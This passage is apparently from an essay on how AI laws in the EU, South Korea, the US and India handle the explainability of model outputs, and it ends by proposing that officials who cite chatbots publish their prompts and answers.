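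The Act comes closest to addressing interpretability in its rules on human oversight. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the "interpretation tools and methods available". The article allows evidence from activations but does not require it.

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, entitles people subject to some fully automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Taylor notes that lawyers have disagreed about whether this amounts to a right to explanation. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice held that it does, in the case of a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The court said that giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but that telling her how much different personal data would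 have changed the result might be. Researchers get this kind of evidence by editing a prompt.

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, nine months before Lee's post. It requires companies that provide "high-impact" AI to be ready to explain its final results, the main criteria behind them and the data used in training, as far as technically feasible. Explaining the main criteria is quite close to what the first premise of the argument for trust requires. But the high-impact category covers areas such as health care, lending and eligibility for public services, so it probably doesn't extend to a president quoting a general-purpose chatbot.

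An executive order of July 2025 requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. It forbids developers to intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order lets companies show compliance by disclosing standing instructions, specifications and evaluations, and directs officials to avoid demanding a model's parameters where practicable. An agency could therefore buy a model as "unbiased" without anyone outside the company having examined its internal workings.

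In India, the Kerala High Court adopted a stricter policy for its trial courts in July 2025. Judges there may not use AI to reach findings or judgments, and courts must record every use of an AI tool. The policy makes a person responsible for the decision, so the faithfulness of a model's explanation matters much less.

None of these rules requires evidence from a model's activations, which is probably wise because such evidence is still unreliable. The larger gap is that the rules do little about an official who cites a chatbot in a public argument. Legislators could require her to publish the full prompt, the model version, any stored information about her that the system used, and every answer she received. With these records, Na's advisers could have tested her complaint about Lee's question within a day, without access to Gemini's internals.
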